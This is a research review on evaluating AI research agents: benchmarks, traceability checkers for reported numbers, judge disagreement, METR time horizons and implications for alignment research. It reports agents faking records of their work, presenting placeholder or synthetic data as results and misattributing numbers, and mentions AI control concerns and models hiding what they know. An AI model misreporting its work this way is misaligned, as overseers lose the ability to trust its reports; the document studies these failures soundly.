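*AstaBench* includes a control called Faker, in which a model invents the report, code and results without doing any research. Faker completed no whole task, but it earned credit for some steps, as a survey by Zhang and colleagues notes. An agent can fake the record of its work, so a grader who reads that record can still be fooled. A stricter grader would delete the agent's results and rerun its code, as *PaperBenchX* does.

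None of the original agents completed more than 5% of the ordinary tasks or 3% of the hard ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, report a better result for their own system, which checks its claims against its code and files before submitting. Using a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it fully completed four of the 40 hard tasks (10%) and met 82% of the criteria. These figures are consistent, since a typical task has about 13 criteria, and a system with an independent 82% chance of meeting each one would complete about 8% of tasks. The 82% is the share of required steps that the report, code and files together supported, and Li and colleagues stress that it is not a mark for quality.

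Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten of the 201 tasks in *MLR-Bench*. In eight of them, the results came from unverified placeholder or synthetic data, which agents often used after an experiment had failed to run. The resulting papers could still read well, and the model judges rated writing based on these experiments higher for clarity than for soundness. With only ten tasks, the true rate of such results could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the model dates from early 2025.

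Newer agents seem to invent results much less often. In the *Into the Unknown* submissions, the official judge found hard-coded results in only about 1% of its checks. Most of the failures that *Beyond fabrication* identified were less blatant. The description in the agent's paper didn't match the code in 52% of checks, and reported numbers failed the traceability check in 38%. In one paper, the agent reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Mismatches between description and code appeared in none of the checks for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 56% to 84% for the six weakest agents.

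### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where unsupported numbers come from. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right source, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six weren't in the files.

Most unsupported numbers were therefore misattributed, meaning that an agent reported a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that didn't produce it. This was true of 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%), or 81% after the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the sample. The six missing numbers may not have been invented either, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or copied it from an earlier paper.

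In one case, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files showed that the score belonged to the baseline. In another, it reported a cost of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the only matching number in the files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. Both numbers look reasonable, so a reader can't detect either mistake from the paper.

These errors matter even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone, because swapping the baseline's score with the new method's can reverse a conclusion. They should be easier to prevent than deliberately invented results. Software could insert each number into the paper from the result file, so the agent never has to retype it.

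### Tracing a number to its source

Searching the agent's files for a number is a poor way to check it, because the files contain so many numbers that a match is likely by chance, and because a misattributed number does appear in them. In the two labelled samples, a simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Of the numbers deliberately altered to be wrong, 88% still matched something in the files.

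Their checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported value, ignores large blocks of raw data, and calculates a context score for each remaining entry:

context score = shared words ÷ (√distinct words in both × √words in the claim)

Suppose the long-document paper contains the claim "accuracy was 0.724 with the fact in the middle". Its main words are "accuracy", "fact" and "middle". A result file lists 0.724 under the label "middle accuracy mean". The claim and the label share two words and contain four distinct words between them, so the score is 2 ÷ (√4 × √3) = 0.58, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12. A timer reading of 0.724 would share no words with the claim and score zero.

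The checker then repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby wrong values such as 0.722 and 0.726. The real number has to score higher than all of them. If the file also listed 0.726 as "middle accuracy mean" for another model, that decoy would tie with the real number, and the checker would not certify the claim. The context score mainly catches real numbers from the wrong source, while the decoys protect against chance matches. With the context score alone, the checker accepted 18.9% of deliberately wrong values. Adding the decoys reduced this to 1.3%.

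Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, people judged 78 (92%) to be traceable to the right source. But it certified only about 23% of all reported results, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable too. An uncertified number is therefore worth having a person check, but it isn't evidence of misconduct.

A language model errs in the opposite direction. Given the same excerpts as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In the part of the sample kept for testing, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the checker accepted were traceable.

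The checker also found differences that scoring with a rubric can miss. Across the 99 submissions it could analyse, it certified on average 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Yet the official judge rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as Sol for integrity. That judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed the rest. But the checker fails to certify many traceable numbers, and nobody has labelled enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm this explanation.

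### Two judges with the same files

Judges who see the record can still disagree. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and rubric as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Opus passed 12 submissions on integrity, while Astra passed six. The two judges gave the same verdict on 22 of the 30.

Random variation probably doesn't explain much of this, because each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same submission more than once. The judges also ranked the agents' developers in the same order, with OpenAI first, Anthropic second and the developers of open models last. A benchmark could therefore use either judge to compare these groups, but the share of papers that pass depends on the judge.

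Compared with Astra, Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between groups was small enough to be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was right more often.

### Traceable numbers from bad experiments

A traceable number can come from a bad experiment. In the hypothetical long-document study, for example, a checker could verify both accuracy figures even though the software had cut the documents short.

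ResearchArena shows that a paper can report its work accurately and still be weak research. Codex's papers almost always matched their files, but the researchers judged 41% of them underpowered, for example because the agent had used only one small dataset. Claude Code's papers had far more mismatches, but only 26% were underpowered. Which agent a grader prefers may therefore depend on whether they care more about honest reporting or the amount of evidence.

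The record also can't show what an agent failed to consider. In one paper on cleaning data, Claude Code didn't cite a very similar earlier method or compare its work with it. Finding that omission required knowledge of the literature, not access to the logs. The reviewers who had the record gave the paper 5.33, so they don't seem to have treated the omission as a major flaw.

### Measuring what the record adds

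There is strong evidence that some faults cannot be detected from a manuscript alone, but much weaker evidence that access to code and logs improves judgments of scientific quality. ResearchArena changed both the reviewers and the materials, so it cannot isolate the effect of the materials, and its human inspectors by design checked integrity rather than novelty. *AstaBench* and *Beyond fabrication* measure whether a report matches the work, which is only part of validity.

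A simple first step would be to repeat the ResearchArena reviews without the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues have released all the papers, code and logs, so the same three agents could review the 117 manuscripts alone, under instructions that differ only where they mention the files. The difference in scores would show how much access to the code and logs changes the reviewers' judgments, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

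To measure accuracy, researchers would need a standard that doesn't depend on either set of reviews. Independent teams could test validity by rerunning each study's main experiment on new data. Specialists could judge novelty and significance by spending several days on each paper, with full access to the record and the literature. The researchers could then randomly assign reviewers to see the manuscript alone or with its record, and measure how often each group identified the better paper in a pair. The sample should include human papers with complete records, because reviewers may be learning to spot the habits of particular agents.

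Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers who saw only the manuscript chose correctly 60% of the time and reviewers who also had the code and logs did so 70% of the time, each group would need to judge about 360 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should also record how long each review takes, since reviewers without the code and logs could use the time saved for a second reading or a literature search.

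## Whether benchmark scores predict success on new research questions

AI systems' scores on checkable research tasks have risen steeply, but people disagree about whether this shows progress towards automating research in general. Some argue that it does, because an agent that can do a day's work now may soon do a month's, and its ability to choose good questions will improve along with its other skills. Others argue that choosing questions and interpreting results are separate abilities, which a model could lack however well it does on tasks that someone else has set up.

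The way companies train models gives some support to the second view. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check success, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it is less suited to work such as picking a research direction, where nobody can define success exactly or see it quickly. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But planning an experiment and finding a bug probably draw on some of the same abilities, so training on one could still help with the other.

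### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known evidence for the first view is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do most of the tasks first, so that each task has a length in human time. METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

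ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)

Here p is the agent's chance of success. When the task is as long as the horizon, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

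METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

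A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. It therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

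None of this shows how well the time horizon applies to research. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, and the people whose times were used to measure task length were new to each project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

### Tasks from OpenAI's own researchers

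A company's own work is closer to real research than a test suite is. In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures by the estimated time a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
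| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This is good evidence that progress extends beyond benchmarks. Success rates still varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between these figures and its horizons. If the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's trend. It was also much shorter than the 27 hours METR's best public model reached.

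The gap looks wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) predicts METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured for its own work and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, Naam predicts a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure therefore works out to about 12 minutes.

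That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's longest measured horizon in November was also about 27 hours, but at 50% success, so Naam's 80% prediction is higher than METR's results would suggest. METR's human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than a company's staff would. And some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

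Even so, these objections would have to account for a very large factor. Benchmark gains most likely do carry over to real research tasks, though only partly, and less so when the user needs reliable work. OpenAI's figures also leave out the work of choosing tasks, since the agents were given ones that researchers had already thought worth doing. In September, OpenAI reported that people still set its priorities and judged the results.

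METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before is a different kind of support, because it concerns the output of a whole laboratory. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's finding that no bottleneck has yet appeared that would stop the acceleration. But people at Anthropic still chose much of what to work on, so faster progress doesn't show that the models could have chosen equally well. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

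### Agents that improved a training method

Supporters of the first view can also cite agents that have outperformed people at research with a measurable goal. One example comes from the automated weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues (2026) in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, researchers have a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one.

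A common score for this problem is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieves:

gap recovered = (student's result − supervisor's result) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's result)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the supervisor's flawed answers. It has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap.

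Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on better training methods and scored the methods by the strong model's performance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents outperformed people in a limited comparison. It also lists a project by the company Weco in which an automated system revised an AI research agent's tools and instructions and kept the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

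These agents had to devise methods and learn from failed ones over many experiments, which is more than carrying out instructions. But people had already judged the problem important and decided how to score it. Today's strong models may also be an imperfect stand-in for a future AI, which could differ from them in ways the score doesn't reflect, such as by hiding what it knows.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

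Some evidence for the second view comes from studies of how well judgments of an idea predict its results. In *MLRC-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues report a near-zero correlation (−0.06) between novelty ratings and measured performance, but this evidence is limited. A language model did the rating, so the result may not apply to expert judgment. The best agent also closed less than a tenth of the gap to the human solution, so there was little success to predict.

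Si and colleagues' 2024 study, which found AI ideas more novel than human ones, did use human experts, 104 in all. The ideas covered seven topics on prompting language models, and Si and colleagues put them all into a similar style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the author. On its own, the result favours the first view because it suggests models were already good at an early, creative part of research.

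*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, tested whether AI ideas kept their earlier lead over human experts' ideas once researchers carried them out. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from an AI or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

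The sample was small and the models date from 2024, so current systems might do much better. Even if they do, an evaluation of research ideas has to include their execution, because an idea that impresses experts on paper may fail when tested. Neither study tests whether systems with higher benchmark scores produce ideas that turn out better when executed, which is the question in dispute.

### SnyderBench

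*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) separates the choice of question from the design of the research. Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had been one of Hall's advisors. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals.

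AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared pairs of proposals without knowing who had written them. Each pair had one proposal from a model and one condensed from a highly cited Snyder paper. For each pair, they chose which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, separately, which proposal would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs won 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. Models from 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control produce groups that are otherwise similar. Almost all leading models released since January beat Snyder's published designs, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

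The comparison seems to be good evidence that the two abilities are separate, but it favored the models on design and Snyder on questions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of design have risen since. Nobody had carried out the studies the models proposed, so some of their designs might fail for lack of data, whereas Snyder's had all worked well enough to publish. Snyder's questions came from highly cited papers, the best of a long career, while each model's 15 proposals were not selected in a comparable way.

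The human graders also didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. They could still prefer Snyder's questions on average, since disagreements about single pairs tend to cancel out, but a model has no clear standard to meet if experts want different things. Hall and Myers suggest that a research question might be valuable partly because a human asked it. That can't easily explain their result, because the graders didn't know which questions came from a human, unless the writing revealed it.

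A better test would have experts choose among questions from models and human researchers, and then have other scientists carry out the studies. Checking whether the answers changed anyone's mind would measure a question's value more reliably than first impressions do.

### The claim that AI has better research taste than experts

Hall and Myers also mention a much stronger claim in support of the first view, that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds a human expert baseline. They trace the claim to a chart that a group called P-Zero published in October 2026.

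The claim is about "experimental" research taste, which in forecasts of AI progress usually means skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. A system could excel at this within a project whose aim somebody else set. As Hall and Myers point out, the claim also concerns AI research, which is much cleaner than political science. An AI researcher can often run an experiment and know within hours whether a choice was good.

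The claim could therefore be true without contradicting SnyderBench. But a doubling of taste means little unless we know the unit, and the significance of beating an expert baseline depends on who the experts were and how long they had. Neither Hall and Myers' summary nor the chart's headline gives those details, so the claim deserves much less weight than METR's horizons, whose method other people have checked.

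METR has also tried to measure judgment directly. In one of its new tests, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than what METR's staff would use.

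Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would and one attempt at each task, with no human help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design informative experiments or interpret results. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The shadow evaluations, which covered only two papers, showed the same contrast between capable engineering and poor research judgment.

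These results suggest that judgment lags behind engineering. They don't show that it has stopped improving, and METR's results suggest that it hasn't.

### What follows for alignment research

The disagreement matters a great deal for alignment because alignment research includes both kinds of question. Some questions can be scored with a metric, such as whether a new training method makes a model less sycophantic. Others are conceptual. For example, if an AI behaves well in every test, what would justify trusting it in a situation where it could seize power? No benchmark can safely recreate that situation, and researchers disagree about what would count as an answer.

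If skill on measurable tasks carries over to conceptual work, AI could help with both at about the same time. If it doesn't, AI will speed up the measurable work first. That includes much of the research that makes AI more capable, since a more capable model usually scores higher on some benchmark. Developers could then have much stronger systems before anyone had made similar progress on the conceptual questions about controlling them.

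In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which relies on experiments, from conceptual research, which relies more on argument. People already have reasonable ways of evaluating experiments, so Carlsmith expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely. AI systems could then run many more experiments on how to supervise and understand other AI systems, and the results might help people trust AI with conceptual research too.

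This is a sensible order of work, and the weak-to-strong study and Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments on ten measurable faults show that its first step is realistic. Moving from the first step to the second is difficult. An experiment can test whether a supervision method works on questions with known answers, but somebody still has to make an argument, itself conceptual, that it will also work on questions without them.

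John Wentworth made a more pessimistic case a few months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Wentworth mainly worries that AI will produce alignment research that looks good to the people in charge but misses the hardest problems. Even if the AI didn't deceive anyone on purpose, its developers could accept a bad answer if they couldn't tell a good argument from a persuasive one.

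A supporter of Carlsmith's approach could reply that people don't have to recognise a complete solution at once. They can ask AI systems to criticise one another's arguments, and they can test any part that contains a prediction. This would help only if the critics were good, and METR's results give some reason for caution, because models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one of its new tests. That task is much closer to conceptual alignment research than a coding test is. A single test is weak evidence, but repeating it with each new model would help show whether Carlsmith's second step is getting closer.

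### Scoring the same systems twice

The disagreement would be much easier to settle if researchers tested the same systems on ordinary benchmarks and on new research questions, with experts grading the answers to the new questions. A strong correlation between the two sets of scores would support the first view, and a weak one would support the second.

Two benchmarks from this year allow a rough first comparison. *PaperBenchX* tests the reproduction of published studies, and *Into the Unknown* tests follow-ups that nobody has published. Both have results for six models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The models' mean scores on *PaperBenchX* correlate at about 0.94 with the share of the scientists' direction-specific criteria they met on *Into the Unknown*. The two rankings are the same except that Fable 5 and Sol swap places.

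This is better evidence for the first view than most of what its supporters cite, because the questions were new. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.57 to 0.99, and part of the correlation comes from including much weaker models. Among the four strongest it is about 0.75, which means very little with four points. OpenAI models graded both tests, so a shared bias could also have raised the correlation. Even with a high correlation, all six models failed at the actual task, as none produced a valid follow-up.

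Most importantly, the scientists had chosen the questions and written the conditions for success. The correlation suggests that benchmark scores predict how well a system investigates a new question, but it doesn't show whether they also predict how well the system chooses one. SnyderBench tested how well 19 models choose questions, and those models would be a useful sample for comparing that ability with benchmark scores.

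A proper study would have each system choose some questions and receive others from scientists, then investigate both kinds. Specialists would grade the results without knowing which system or person had done the work. The analysis would also have to account for release dates. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so two unrelated skills could improve together and look connected. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce this problem.

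Disagreement between graders would hide part of any real relationship:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × expert reliability)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* summarises NeurIPS experiments in which about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, which suggests that a single review has a reliability of about 0.5. Even if the benchmark were perfectly reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 between benchmark and review scores would then appear as about 0.57. Averaging four independent reviews would raise the reliability of the review score to 0.8 and the expected correlation to about 0.72.

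The study would also need many more than six systems. Even with 30, an observed correlation of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.77. If each system answered ten questions and four specialists reviewed every paper, the organisers would need 1,200 reviews. Using fewer questions would reduce that number, but each system's average would then depend more on which questions it was given.

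Nobody has yet run a study on that scale. METR now tests models on both checkable tasks and tasks that rely heavily on judgment, but METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on the judgment-heavy tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. The team behind the shadow evaluations plans to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of unpublished papers. All three were also tested on *PaperBenchX* and *Into the Unknown*, so the new results would add a direct comparison with the judgment of scientists who had worked on the same questions.
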